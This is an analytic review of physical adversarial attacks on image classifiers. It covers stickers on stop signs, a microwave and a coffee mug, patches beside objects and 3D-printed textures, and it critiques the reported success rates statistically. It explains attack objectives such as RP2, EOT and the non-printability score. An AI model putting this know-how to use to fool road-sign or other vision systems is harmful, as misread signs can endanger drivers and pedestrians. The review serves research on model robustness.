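# Do single-sticker attacks on road-sign recognition also work on household objects?

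## What a sticker attack is and three ways it could generalise

An adversarial sticker is a printed pattern that makes an image-recognition model mislabel the object it is stuck to. To a person it may look like graffiti or abstract art. Its maker computes the colours in advance, usually to fool one particular model. *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) describes the best-known case, in which black and white stickers on a real stop sign made a road-sign model label it "Speed Limit 45". The same paper reports a smaller trial in which a single sticker made a general-purpose model label a microwave "phone". The question of whether such attacks also work on household objects has several meanings, and the answer can differ between them.

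### From pixels to a label

An image classifier takes in pixel values and returns a probability for each class on a list that its developers fixed before training. The probabilities add up to one, and the class with the highest probability becomes the label. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, photographed a tabletop with a banana and a notebook on it and ran the picture through the classifier VGG16. "Banana" got 97%, which left at most 3% for the notebook. Training counts only one label per picture as correct, and Brown and colleagues believe that the network therefore learns to pick out the most salient item in the frame. On their account, a patch works by being more salient than any real object.

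Anyone with a copy of the model can compute both its scores and their gradients. The gradient of a class's score gives, for every pixel, how much that score would rise or fall if the pixel changed slightly. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) writes the score as P(y|x), the probability of class y given image x, and uses its gradient. An attacker can usually make a chosen class score highest by changing the pixels slightly in the direction that raises its score, recomputing the gradient and repeating this many times.

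A road-sign classifier sorts images only into classes of road sign, usually between 17 and 43 of them. Eykholt and colleagues attacked two models, one of which was trained on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a dataset of 47 kinds of American sign. It is a small network, with three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer, and it labels 91% of its test images correctly. Before it can classify a sign, a person or another program must crop the sign out of the camera picture and resize it, so that the sign fills nearly the whole image and most of the street is gone.

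A general classifier recognises many kinds of object, typically the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Inception-v3 appears most often in this literature, and Athalye and colleagues list its accuracy on ImageNet as 78.0% before any attack. The input to a general classifier is commonly a whole scene, such as a microwave on a worktop beside a kettle. A sticker that covers a tenth of the microwave then covers much less than a tenth of the image.

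The length of the class list also affects how much a wrong label matters. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, point out that ImageNet has so many similar classes that an attack can succeed by turning one breed of sled dog into another, a result they call uninteresting. Short lists can also have similar classes, and the second road-sign model of Eykholt and colleagues has separate ones for speed limits of 70, 80 and 100. But labelling a stop sign as any speed limit is a serious error, unlike labelling a coffee mug as a cup, which is hardly an error at all.

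An object detector differs from both kinds of classifier because it finds and labels several objects in a whole scene, without needing the picture cropped first. Eykholt and colleagues cropped their photographs by hand and left detectors out of their paper's scope. Within months, another group tried the stop-sign stickers on standard detectors and found that they didn't work (*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, 2017). Eykholt and colleagues also mention an improved version of their method that did succeed against a detector. Brown and colleagues, whose patch is designed to make a classifier answer "toaster", expected a detector to report a toaster where the patch lay and to label the rest of the scene as before. A sticker's success rate against a classifier is therefore a poor guide to how a detector would respond to it.

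### Patches, targets and the attacker's knowledge

A doctored input is called an adversarial example, which NIST (2025), the American standards institute, defines as a test sample that stays similar to the original but changes the model's prediction to the attacker's choice. Early examples altered every pixel by an amount too small for people to notice. An adversarial patch is a visible pattern that replaces only one confined part of the image, and a sticker is a patch printed and stuck on an object. The literature uses these terms inconsistently. *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems* (Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues, 2023) reserves "patch" for patterns of uniform shape and "sticker" for irregular ones, while *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision* (Wei, Tang and colleagues, 2022) classes the stop-sign stickers as patches.

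A targeted attack succeeds only if the model gives the wrong label that the attacker chose in advance, such as "phone" for a microwave. In an untargeted attack, any wrong label counts. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a given sticker's untargeted success rate can never be lower than its targeted rate, and comparing rates from two papers means little without knowing which kind each counted. Papers also differ in which images they include in the denominator. Eykholt and colleagues count a photograph only if the model correctly labelled the clean object from the same distance and angle, so that ordinary mistakes don't count as successes. Guesmi and colleagues give a formula that divides by all adversarial examples. Studies on datasets often report robust test error instead, which is the share of test images that the model gets wrong before or after the attack is applied.

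A white-box attacker knows the model, including its weights (the numbers set by training). A black-box attacker lacks this knowledge and can at most submit pictures and see the model's answers. NIST calls black-box attacks the most practical kind, and says researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst adversary it could face. A high white-box success rate is therefore closer to an upper limit on how often real attacks would succeed than to a forecast.

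### Printing the pattern and photographing it

Kurakin and colleagues were the first to show that an adversarial example could still fool a classifier after being printed and photographed. They altered ImageNet pictures, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages with a phone and ran Inception-v3 on the cropped photographs. In one set of 102 randomly chosen pictures, they changed each pixel value by at most 16 on a 256-level scale. The model correctly labelled 36.4% of the photographed adversarial pictures, compared with 79.8% of the photographed clean ones.

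That was the crudest of their three methods. The most refined one cut accuracy to 1.0% on the computer, but accuracy rose to 60.0% after the images were printed and photographed. Subtle patterns depend on exact pixel values, which printing and photographing destroy. The conditions also favoured the attacker, with normal indoor light and the camera pointing roughly straight at the page. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, concluded that such prints seem to work only in limited settings like these.

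*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) recounts that one group soon claimed adversarial examples were no concern for self-driving cars, because a moving car views a sign under constantly changing conditions. Researchers answered within the year with physical attacks. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) identifies the first robust ones as the 3D-printed objects of Athalye and colleagues and the stop-sign stickers. Brown's patch followed in December 2017. *Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the original print-and-photograph experiment with six pictures and a newer phone, using the model's outputs on the photographed versions to guide the attack. Accuracy fell to zero in many cases, though the changes were still too faint to notice. The paper identifies distortion from printing as the major obstacle.

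A sticker on a real object faces more obstacles than a printed page does. Eykholt and colleagues list them for a road sign. The camera's distance and angle keep changing, which changes the size and shape of the sticker in the image. Light and weather also vary, and there may be dirt on the lens or the sign. The attacker can alter the object but not the background, which shifts with the viewpoint. The pattern has to be strong enough for the camera to register, and printers reproduce some colours badly and others not at all. Most of this applies equally in a kitchen, although the distances are shorter and weather is not a factor.

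The standard solution is to compute the pattern against many views at once. Athalye and colleagues call their version Expectation Over Transformation (EOT). The attacker first chooses the range of conditions in which the pattern must work. A typical recipe in the survey by Guesmi and colleagues allows rotation by up to 20 degrees either way, scaling to between 0.25 and 1.25 times the original size, and small shifts in brightness and contrast. At each step, the program renders the pattern under a new batch of random conditions from that range, finds the small colour change that would most raise the target label's average score across the batch, and applies it. Over many rounds, colours that help only from one exact angle fade out, leaving a pattern that works tolerably from most views. On 1,000 ImageNet pictures, altered on a computer and not printed, the method produced the attacker's label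 in 96.4% of random views on average.

The wider the range of views a pattern must work across, the larger the change it has to make. Athalye and colleagues found that surviving rotation alone takes a smaller change than surviving rotation, shifting and rescaling together. The attacker also has to guess the range. Eykholt and colleagues thought computer-made distortions were too crude, so they added real photographs of the sign from various distances and angles. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, also uses a mask to confine the pattern to chosen areas of the object, and a penalty on colours that a printer cannot reproduce. According to *AdvScene* (2026), this kind of sampling is still the common approach, and a patch is fixed once deployed, with its effect then depending on the camera's path, the object's pose, the distance and the surroundings.

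Brown and colleagues averaged over one thing more. Their program looks for the patch q that makes the following average as large as possible:

$$S(q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N} \log P\big(c \mid I_k(q)\big)$$

Here c is the label the attacker wants, and Iₖ(q) is the k-th of N training pictures, with the patch randomly rotated and rescaled, then pasted in at a random place. The pictures are varied ImageNet photographs, so training tends to produce a patch that works whatever else is in view. If all the pictures show one stop sign instead, the same method yields a sticker for that sign.

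### Three meanings of "generalise"

When a paper reports that an attack generalises, it may be making any of three claims.

**The method works on a new object.** An attacker who has made a sticker for a stop sign photographs a microwave, runs the program again and prints a second sticker with a different pattern. Only the procedure carries over, so each new object needs its own sticker. The microwave result of Eykholt and colleagues is an example. They presented it to show the generality of RP2, and they computed the sticker for that particular microwave and the Inception-v3 classifier, with full access to the model.

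**A finished sticker works on other objects.** In transfer across objects, moving the sticker from the microwave to a toaster would still make the model classify the object as a phone. A universal patch is designed for this, since it is computed to work on many images or objects. RP2 is not, because it averages over images of only one object.

The idea that one pattern can fool a network on many images is older than patches. In *Universal adversarial perturbations*, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016) used 10,000 pictures to compute a single faint change to the whole image, then added it to 50,000 others. It changed the label that a network called VGG-F gave to 93.7% of them. The change was digital, and any change of label counted as a success, so the result shows that one pattern can disturb very different pictures but is not evidence about stickers on appliances.

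**A finished sticker works on other models**, which is called transfer across models. For example, the same sticker on a stop sign might fool a car with a different road-sign classifier, or the same sticker on a microwave might fool a different phone app. An attacker without access to the target model usually depends on transfer, because they have to make the sticker using another model. Eykholt and colleagues left the black-box use of RP2 as "an open question".

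The early evidence for transfer across models is thin. Kurakin and colleagues showed a printed picture of a washing machine to an image-recognition app on a phone, and the app mislabelled the adversarial version. They say the app used a different model from the one they had attacked, but according to the 2018 survey it ran Google's Inception model, so the two may have been similar. They also gave no success rate for the demonstration. Brown and colleagues tried their printed patch on a commercial app and found some transfer, but only when the patch filled a significant part of the picture.

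An attack can generalise in one of these ways but not in another. The change that altered 93.7% of labels on VGG-F altered only 42.1% on VGG-16, a different network with the same 1,000 classes, so it transferred well across images but much less well across models. A universal patch that works on a microwave proves that a working sticker exists for microwaves, but it may have to be far larger than one computed for a particular microwave. Brown and colleagues note that reliable success across all images and positions on an unknown model takes a significantly larger patch than an untargeted attack on a single image with full access to the model. A universal patch that fails on the microwave therefore doesn't show whether a sticker computed for that microwave would succeed.

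Comparing a stop sign with a microwave is an awkward way to test any of this, because the model usually changes along with the object. A classifier whose 17 classes are all road signs has no correct label for a microwave. To get a meaningful result from moving the finished stop-sign sticker onto a microwave, an experimenter would also have to switch to a general classifier. If the sticker then failed, the cause could be either the new object or the new model.

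## One attack method tried on a stop sign, a microwave and a coffee mug

Eykholt and colleagues tried one method, RP2, on road signs and two household objects. The same team first circulated this work as a preprint, *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017). In still photographs, their stickers produced the attacker's label in 67% to 100% of views of a stop sign, 90% of views of a microwave and 71% of views of a coffee mug. However, each figure is based on only 10 to 15 photographs, and the trials differed in much more than the object.

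### What RP2 computes

RP2 builds on an ordinary attack on a single digital picture. Call the picture x, the change to its pixels δ, and the classifier f, with weights θ. The attacker wants the smallest change that makes the classifier return a chosen label y*:

$$\min_{\delta}\; H(x+\delta,\,x)\quad\text{subject to}\quad f_\theta(x+\delta)=y^*$$

H measures how much the altered picture differs from the original. The condition on the right is awkward for a method that works by small steps, because the label either flips or doesn't, and a near miss looks the same as a complete failure. Evtimov and colleagues therefore follow earlier attacks in replacing the condition with a cost:

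$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\lVert\delta\rVert_p + J\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y^*\big)$$

J is the loss, which measures how far the model's output is from the target label. A common choice is the negative logarithm of the target's probability, which is about 1.6 when that probability is 20% and about 0.1 when it is 90%. The first term is the size of the change, and λ sets its weight relative to the loss. Lowering λ allows a stronger pattern if the attack needs one.

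This is still an attack on one picture from one viewpoint. The full RP2 objective adds a mask, a cost for unprintable colours and an average over many views:

$$\arg\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\lVert M_x\cdot\delta\rVert_p+\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)+\mathbb{E}_{x_i\sim X^V}\,J\big(f_\theta(x_i+T_i(M_x\cdot\delta)),\,y^*\big)$$

The mask Mₓ is a grid of zeros and ones, the same size as the classifier's input. Multiplying δ by it erases every change outside the chosen area, so the first term penalizes only changes inside the sticker. The mask also sets the sticker's outline. On a stop sign, the team shaped it like graffiti, which people are used to seeing on signs and ignoring.

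NPS stands for non-printability score, which the team took from earlier work on printed spectacle frames that fool face recognition. It is defined by Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, in *Supplemental material of “Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification”*, as:

$$\mathrm{NPS}(\delta)=\sum_{\hat p\in R(\delta)}\;\prod_{p'\in P}\lvert \hat p-p'\rvert$$

Here P is the set of colours the printer can produce, and R(δ) is the set of different colours in the pattern. For each colour in the pattern, the program multiplies its distances from all the printable colours. If the printer can produce the colour exactly, one of those distances is zero, and so is the product. Suppose a printer had only black (0) and white (1). A mid-grey would score 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, a very dark grey of 0.1 would score 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and black would score 0. Minimising the sum of these products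 moves the pattern towards colours the printer can produce.

The last term is the most important and, like EOT, averages over many views. Xⱽ stands for the range of pictures in which the object might appear, and E for the average over pictures xᵢ drawn from that range. Some of these pictures are real photographs, taken in different light and from different positions. The computer makes the rest by cropping the object at random, changing the brightness and applying spatial distortions.

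The average only makes sense if the pattern moves with the object, so the alignment function Tᵢ adjusts the pattern to match each photograph. If a photograph shows the sign rotated by ten degrees, Tᵢ rotates the pattern by ten degrees before adding it. Without this step, the program would design a pattern that stays fixed in front of the camera instead of one stuck to the sign. Once the optimisation has finished, the attacker prints the pattern, cuts it out and sticks it on the object.

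The attack's objective isn't specific to road signs, so the team could use it unchanged on a microwave once they had a classifier with a microwave class.

### Choosing where the sticker goes

Evtimov and colleagues noticed that the position of the mask affected how well an attack worked. They suggest that, to a classifier, an object has strong and weak physical features, and that a sticker should cover the weak ones. They run the optimisation twice to find these.

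In the first run, the mask covers the whole surface of the sign, and the size penalty uses the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute changes to all the pixels. Changing one pixel by 10 or ten pixels by 1 each gives the same L1 penalty of 10. Under the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squared changes, the first penalty is still 10 but the second is only about 3.2. Because L1 doesn't reduce the penalty for spreading a change thinly, the first run concentrates the change on the few pixels where it affects the score most. The researchers then place a smaller mask where the changes cluster. The second run uses the L2 norm and computes the pattern that they will print within that mask.

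In the course slides *Physical Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Evtimov writes that a mask should either be large or sit on "sensitive" regions. An octagonal mask the shape of the stop sign gave very good results.

There is little evidence for weak regions. The team gives no figures for the same sticker in different positions, which would be the obvious test. They suggest that their graffiti sticker did worse than their abstract one partly because its shape didn't match the regions that mattered, but the two stickers differed in outline as well as position. If the hypothesis is right, success on a new object would depend partly on whether a sticker can be placed on its weak region, and that could easily differ between a flat sign and a curved mug.

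### The road-sign trials

The team attacked two road-sign classifiers. Evtimov and colleagues trained LISA-CNN, a small network with 17 classes of American sign, on 4,083 cropped pictures, each resized to 32 by 32 pixels. GTSRB-CNN has 43 classes of German sign. The team had no German stop sign to put stickers on, so they replaced the German stop signs in GTSRB-CNN's data with American ones. GTSRB-CNN correctly labelled 95.7% of its test images and 99.4% of the team's own 181 stop-sign images.

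For the still trials, they photographed a stop sign from 15 positions. At 5 feet they used five angles, from 0 to 60 degrees, and at 10 feet they used 0, 15 and 30 degrees. They took pictures at 0 and 15 degrees from 15 and 20 feet, and only head-on from 25, 30 and 40 feet. The success rate is:

$$\frac{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(A(c^{d,g}))=y^*\;\wedge\; f_\theta(c^{d,g})=y\}}{\sum_{c\in C}\mathbb{1}\{f_\theta(c^{d,g})=y\}}$$

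Here, c with the superscripts d and g is the photograph of the clean object from distance d and angle g, and A(c) is the matching photograph with the sticker on. The true label is y and the attacker's label is y*. Each 1{…} equals 1 if the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. A view in which the classifier misclassifies the clean object is therefore excluded from both the numerator and the denominator. LISA-CNN classified every clean sign correctly, so its rates are all out of 15.

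The graffiti sticker, which spelled LOVE and HATE, made LISA-CNN classify the stop sign as "Speed Limit 45" in 10 of the 15 views (66.67%). The attack failed in the other five, all from 10 feet or closer. LISA-CNN classified four of those as "Stop", though with no more than 40% confidence, and the fifth as "Yield".

The black and white abstract-art stickers succeeded in all 15 views. The margin was smallest at 5 feet and 45 degrees, where the classifier gave "Speed Limit 45" 37% and "Stop" 31%. At 15 feet or more, "Speed Limit 45" never got less than 67%.

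For GTSRB-CNN, the team computed a new set of abstract-art stickers with "Speed Limit 80" as the target, which succeeded in 12 of 15 views (80%). The classifier was usually very confident, whichever label it gave. From 10 feet away, it labeled the sign "Speed Limit 80" with 98% confidence head-on, but "Stop" with 75% confidence at 15 degrees. The other two failures were "Stop" at 15 feet and 15 degrees, with 90% confidence, and "Keep Right" at 5 feet and 45 degrees. The stickers did work at 15 degrees from both 5 feet and 20 feet, so the failures don't follow a simple pattern of angle or distance.

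Another trial tested a different sign on the same model, LISA-CNN. The team printed a poster of a Right Turn sign with only the arrow altered, using a higher λ to keep the change faint. The model classified it as "Stop", the target, in 11 of 15 views (73.33%), and as "Yield" or "Added Lane" in the other four. Its confidence in the top label ranged from 13% to 52%. A poster of a stop sign, with faint changes across the whole surface, had succeeded in all 15 views at an average confidence of 80.51%. The attack's success rate can therefore differ about as much between two road signs as between a road sign and a mug. But the mask, the strength of the pattern and the target label changed along with the sign, so this trial doesn't isolate the effect of the object either.

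The team also filmed the stop sign with a phone from a moving car. They started about 250 feet away, drove along a straight road at up to 20 miles an hour, and classified every tenth frame. The abstract-art stickers produced the target label in 28 of 33 frames on LISA-CNN (84.8%) and in 28 of 32 on GTSRB-CNN (87.5%). Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference. The team thought a self-driving car would probably classify a series of frames and take a majority vote. With these results, that vote would have produced the target label.

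All these rates depend on careful cropping. The researchers cropped each picture by hand before classifying it, to match the clean pictures they had given to RP2. They later repeated the abstract-art attack with partly random crops that were only guaranteed to contain most of the sign. The targeted rate averaged 70% on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN, compared with 100% and 80% with hand cropping in the still trials. The untargeted rates were 90% and 100%. Some of those errors may have come from the bad crops rather than the attack. The team doesn't say how often the models misread a clean sign cropped the same way.

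### The microwave and the mug

For the household objects, Eykholt and colleagues switched to Inception-v3. They used only stickers, because a poster covering a whole microwave or mug might look suspicious, and computed a separate sticker for each object. They list the model's top two labels for every view.

The researchers photographed the microwave from 10 positions between 2 and 20 feet away, and the model answered "phone" in nine of them. At 15 feet it correctly answered "microwave", with 36% confidence against 20% for "phone". The sticker worked again at 20 feet, but the model's confidence in "phone" was only 31%, compared with 78% at 2 feet. Since the model's only other answer was the correct one, the attack's success rate is 90% whether we count only "phone" or any wrong label.

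The test used 14 views of the mug, from 8 to 32 inches away, with "cash machine" as the target label. The model gave that label in 10 of them, or 71.4%. The sticker succeeded in all eight views up to 20 inches but in only two of the six from 24 inches onwards. Up to 16 inches, the model was more confident in "cash machine" at 15 degrees (94% to 99%) than head-on (53% to 66%).

In the four views where the attack failed to make "cash machine" the top label, the model answered "pitcher". This counts as a wrong label, so the mug's untargeted success rate is 100%. But a pitcher is also a vessel with a handle, and an attacker would gain little from this mistake. "Mug" is among the top two labels in only one of the 14 views, at 32 inches and 15 degrees, with 14% confidence. The sticker, or simply having any sticker on the mug, pushed the correct label down even in the four failures.

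The supplement doesn't list results for the clean objects. If the team applied the same success formula, the denominators of 10 and 14 imply that Inception-v3 recognised the clean microwave and mug in every view. It is also unclear whether the team cropped the microwave pictures. The main text describes cropping every image by hand, but the supplement labels its microwave photographs "uncropped" and its mug photographs "cropped". These labels may describe only the pictures as printed. If the microwave pictures went into the classifier uncropped, the microwave at 20 feet was a tenth as tall in the image as at 2 feet, and the sticker shrank with it. The road signs nearly filled the classifier's input at every distance.

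Later accounts add little. Evtimov's doctoral thesis, *Disrupting Machine Learning* (2021), repeats the 90% and 71.4% rates without describing new household trials. Kevin Eykholt's thesis, *Designing and Evaluating Physical Adversarial Attacks and Defenses for Machine Learning Algorithms*, focuses on classifying and locating traffic signs. A research poster, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Image Classifiers and Object Detectors*, shows both household stickers but gives no rates.

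In the course slides, Evtimov gives the mug attack an 81% success rate instead of the published 71.4%, with no explanation. With 14 views, 11 successes would give 79% and 12 would give 86%, so the 81% must come from another set of photographs or another way of counting; 13 out of 16 would fit. The published figure is the better one to use because it is backed by the result for every view, but the discrepancy suggests that the success rate depends on which views are chosen.

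### Matching the views

The simplest objection to comparing these rates is that the team photographed the household objects from easier angles, only 0 and 15 degrees, compared with up to 60 for the stop sign. In the 11 views of the sign at 15 degrees or less, the abstract-art stickers succeeded 11 times on LISA-CNN and 9 times on GTSRB-CNN, and the graffiti sticker succeeded 9 times. Excluding the wider angles raises the abstract-art stickers' rate on GTSRB-CNN only from 80% to 82%, but it raises the graffiti sticker's rate from 67% to 82%, because three of that sticker's five failures were at wider angles.

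Distance is harder to compare because Eykholt and colleagues used a shorter range for the household objects, citing their smaller size. For a given camera, how large an object appears depends on its distance divided by its height. The stop sign is 76 cm tall, the microwave 24 cm and the mug 11.2 cm. At the farthest positions in the still trials, the camera was therefore about 16 heights from the stop sign (40 feet), 25 heights from the microwave (20 feet) and 7 heights from the mug (32 inches). By this measure, the microwave test was harder than the stop sign test, and the mug test was much easier.

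The microwave sticker succeeded in all eight views within the range of the stop sign's still photographs. Its single failure came at 19 heights, farther away than any of those photographs. The drive-by videos began at about 100 heights from the sign, but the team reports only an overall success rate for each video, not results by distance. The mug sticker began to fail at about 5 heights, while the stop-sign stickers kept working much farther away. However, only six of the stop-sign views fall within the mug's range of distances and angles. The GTSRB-CNN and graffiti stickers each succeeded in four of those six, or 67%, slightly below the mug's 71%. LISA-CNN's abstract-art stickers succeeded in all six.

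So the ranking of the objects depends on which sign sticker is the benchmark and which views are included. Dividing by the object's height also doesn't account for the sticker's size, which may matter more than the object's size.

### How much 10 or 14 photographs can show

With so few photographs, chance could account for differences of this size. An exact 95% interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, gives the range of underlying success rates that are reasonably compatible with a count. For s successes in n independent trials, its lower end p_L and upper end p_U satisfy:

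$$\sum_{k=s}^{n}\binom{n}{k}p_L^{\,k}(1-p_L)^{n-k}=0.025,\qquad \sum_{k=0}^{s}\binom{n}{k}p_U^{\,k}(1-p_U)^{n-k}=0.025$$

For the microwave, s is 9 and n is 10. If the true rate were 55.5%, nine or more successes would occur 2.5% of the time. If it were 99.7%, nine or fewer would also occur 2.5% of the time. The table gives the interval for each sticker in the still trials.

| Object and sticker | Classifier | Target label | Angles | Farthest view, in object heights | Targeted successes | Exact 95% interval |
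|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop sign, graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 0–60° | 16 | 10 of 15 | 38–88% |
| Stop sign, abstract art | LISA-CNN | Speed Limit 45 | 0–60° | 16 | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Stop sign, abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | Speed Limit 80 | 0–60° | 16 | 12 of 15 | 52–96% |
| Microwave | Inception-v3 | Phone | 0° and 15° | 25 | 9 of 10 | 56–99.7% |
| Coffee mug | Inception-v3 | Cash machine | 0° and 15° | 7 | 10 of 14 | 42–92% |

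All five intervals overlap, and even the gap between the microwave and the mug could easily be due to chance. If both stickers were equally effective and every view were independent, a split at least this unlikely would occur about 36% of the time (Fisher's exact test).

But the views aren't independent, so even these wide intervals are too narrow. All ten microwave photographs show the same microwave with the same printed sticker, and one model classified them all. If the sticker had been printed slightly too dark, every photograph would share the fault. Neighbouring camera positions also give similar pictures, which tend to succeed or fail together. For example, all four of the mug's failures are among its six farthest views, and the chance of that would be 15 in 1,001 if failures were random. The mug's 71.4% success rate therefore depends partly on which distances the team measured. It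 would have been 100% if they had stopped at 20 inches and 33% if they had started at 24 inches.

For a claim about household objects in general, the sample size is two: the microwave and the mug. Taking a hundred more photographs of the same mug would show more precisely how well that sticker works on that mug, but would provide very little evidence about other mugs, and even less about kettles or chairs.

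### What changed together and what is missing

Between the stop sign and the microwave, the team changed the object, the classifier, the number of classes, the target label, the range of views and the number of stickers, which went from several to one. Any of these changes could have made the attack easier or harder, and effects that cancelled out could have produced similar success rates. A cleaner comparison would have used Inception-v3 and one target label for every object. ImageNet has a "street sign" class, so the team could have included a road sign.

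There was also no blank-sticker control, meaning a plain or randomly coloured sticker of the same size in the same place. The clean photographs show that the model recognises the bare object, but they can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of covering part of the object. This matters most for the untargeted rates. A blank sticker might well make the model label a mug a "pitcher", but it is much less likely to make it choose "cash machine", one label out of 1,000, with 99% confidence. The targeted results are therefore good evidence that the pattern itself had an effect, but the mug's untargeted 100% is not. The road-sign trials lack the same control, and with only 17 or 43 labels available, a blank sticker would be more likely to produce the target label by chance.

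The team didn't report trying the microwave sticker on a second microwave or any other object. Their results therefore support generalisation only in the first sense, that the method can produce a working sticker for a new object.

They later tested transfer across models, but with stop signs and object detectors. Their blog post *Physical adversarial examples against deep neural networks* (Evtimov, Eykholt and colleagues, 2017) described stickers computed to hide a stop sign from the detector YOLO. The stickers also worked on a second detector, Faster R-CNN, though less well. The researchers had to simulate a wider range of conditions to fool detectors than to fool classifiers, probably because a detector uses more of the surrounding scene.

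The follow-up paper, *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (2018), measured how well the attack transferred to a second model. A poster computed for YOLO fooled Faster R-CNN in 85.9% of video frames in the lab but only 40.2% outdoors. It fooled YOLO itself in 72.5% of frames outdoors. Switching models therefore reduced the poster's success mainly outdoors. Conditions in a kitchen are closer to those in the lab, but the household trials did not test a second model.

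## Photographs of other everyday objects with patches or printed surfaces

Two objects and one classifier are a narrow basis for conclusions about household objects. Other researchers have photographed bananas, backpacks, a baseball, keyboards and a jersey for general classifiers to label. Few stuck a pattern onto the object, as Eykholt and colleagues did with the microwave and the mug. Some laid the pattern beside the object, some printed it over the whole surface, and one group put it on the camera lens.

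### Patches beside the object

Brown and colleagues printed their "toaster" patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on the table near a banana. VGG16 had classified the image as a banana before the patch was added, and afterwards classified it as a toaster with 99% confidence. This was a white-box attack, because the team had computed the patch jointly on five ImageNet networks, including VGG16. They advise keeping the printed patch within 20 degrees of upright. The demonstration shows that a patch can change how a common object is classified without touching it, but the published camera evidence is limited to these two photographs and a video, with no success rate.

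They measured their success rates on a computer. For each patch size, they pasted the patch at random places into 400 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures, enough to estimate each rate to within about five percentage points. Patches that covered more of the picture succeeded more often. As a control, they pasted in a picture of a real toaster, which did much worse than the computed patches.

The effect of size fits Brown and colleagues' idea that the patch works by being salient, but a larger patch also hides more of the scene and gives the attacker more pixels to control, which could explain the effect too. Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, tested the idea more directly. They computed patches that people hardly notice and used Grad-CAM, which maps the regions of a picture that contributed most to a label. In about 70% of cases, the region of highest attention didn't overlap the patch. Yet in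 digital tests these patches, which covered 14% of the picture, produced the label "toaster" more than 99% of the time on each of four networks. So a patch can work without drawing the network's attention, at least as Grad-CAM measures it, though Brown and colleagues' conspicuous patch may still work by being salient.

If a patch works simply because it stands out more than everything else in the frame, it should work about equally well next to a kettle or a chair. Casper, Nadeau and colleagues ran a relevant trial in *Robust Feature-Level Adversaries are Interpretability Tools* (2021), photographing the same finished patches beside several different objects.

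Their method adjusts the internal values of an image generator, a network that produces realistic pictures, rather than the patch's pixels, so the patch tends to look like an object instead of coloured noise. Extra terms in the objective penalise a patch that looks like the target class by itself. The team made 100 patches for ResNet50, each computed to work on any picture, and printed the 10 that scored best in digital tests. They photographed each printed patch next to each of nine objects (a backpack, a banana, a bath towel, a lemon, jeans, a spatula, sunglasses, toilet tissue and a toaster), which made 90 photographs. ResNet50 had labelled all nine objects correctly without a patch.

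On average, the network gave the target label 31.2% confidence, compared with 0.24% when the team digitally pasted ordinary pictures of the target class into scenes. The printed patches clearly had an effect, even on objects for which they hadn't been computed. But average confidence isn't a success rate. With an average of 31.2%, the target can have received more than half the probability in at most 56 of the 90 photographs, and the true number could be much lower. The standard deviation was 31.8 points, about as large as the average, so some photographs must have worked far better than others. The average doesn't show whether this was due to the objects, the patches or the camera position. The team also used the best 10 of 100 patches, so the result is better than a typical patch would achieve.

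### Patterns printed over the whole object

Athalye and colleagues let the attacker change the object's entire surface. They began with digital models of a turtle and a baseball and computed a colour pattern, called a texture, for each. At every step, their program drew the object in a new set of random poses. For a given pose, each pixel of the drawing is a weighted sum of texture pixels plus a constant, so the drawing can be written as Mx + b, where x is the texture, M records where each part of the texture lands in the picture, and b is the background. The gradient of this function is easy to compute, so the program could work out how each spot of the texture affected the target's score. The poses covered every rotation, and the program also randomly varied the lighting, camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors.

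The team then had both objects 3D-printed in colour, walked around them taking 100 photographs of each, and classified the photographs with Inception-v3. They had chosen the target labels at random: "rifle" for the turtle and "espresso" for the baseball. Inception-v3 classified the turtle as a rifle in 82% of its photographs, as another wrong object in 16% and as a turtle in 2%. It classified the baseball as espresso in 59%, as another wrong object in 31% and as a baseball in 10%. It had correctly classified prints with normal colours every time.

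Exact 95% intervals for the two targeted rates are 73% to 89% for the turtle and 49% to 69% for the baseball. They don't overlap, unlike those for the microwave and the mug. Photographs taken while walking around one object aren't independent, but a 23-point gap probably reflects a real difference. That difference may not come from the objects themselves, because "espresso" may be a harder target than "rifle", and the team found that colour accuracy varied from one print to the next.

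When the turtle wasn't labeled a "rifle", the most common wrong labels were "revolver", "holster" and "assault rifle", and the baseball often became "coffee" or "bakery". The mug, by contrast, was mistaken for a "pitcher", which is close to the truth. An awkward camera angle doesn't easily explain errors that cluster around the attacker's label, so the turtle's untargeted rate of 98% is more convincing than the mug's 100%.

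In simulation, Athalye and colleagues tested 10 digital models: a barrel, a baseball, a dog, an orange, a turtle, a clownfish, a sofa, a teddy bear, a car and a taxi. They computed textures for 20 random targets per model and viewed each texture in 100 random poses. The target label appeared in 83.4% of views on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points and a long tail of textures that did much worse. The published figures combine all 200 textures, so the tail could come from a few difficult objects or from difficult targets spread across all ten.

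A texture covers much more of the object than a sticker, which should make the attack easier. But the turtle's texture had to work from every side, while the camera facing the microwave sticker was never more than 15 degrees off centre. The turtle's 82% is therefore not an upper limit on what a sticker could achieve.

### Signs and household objects before one classifier

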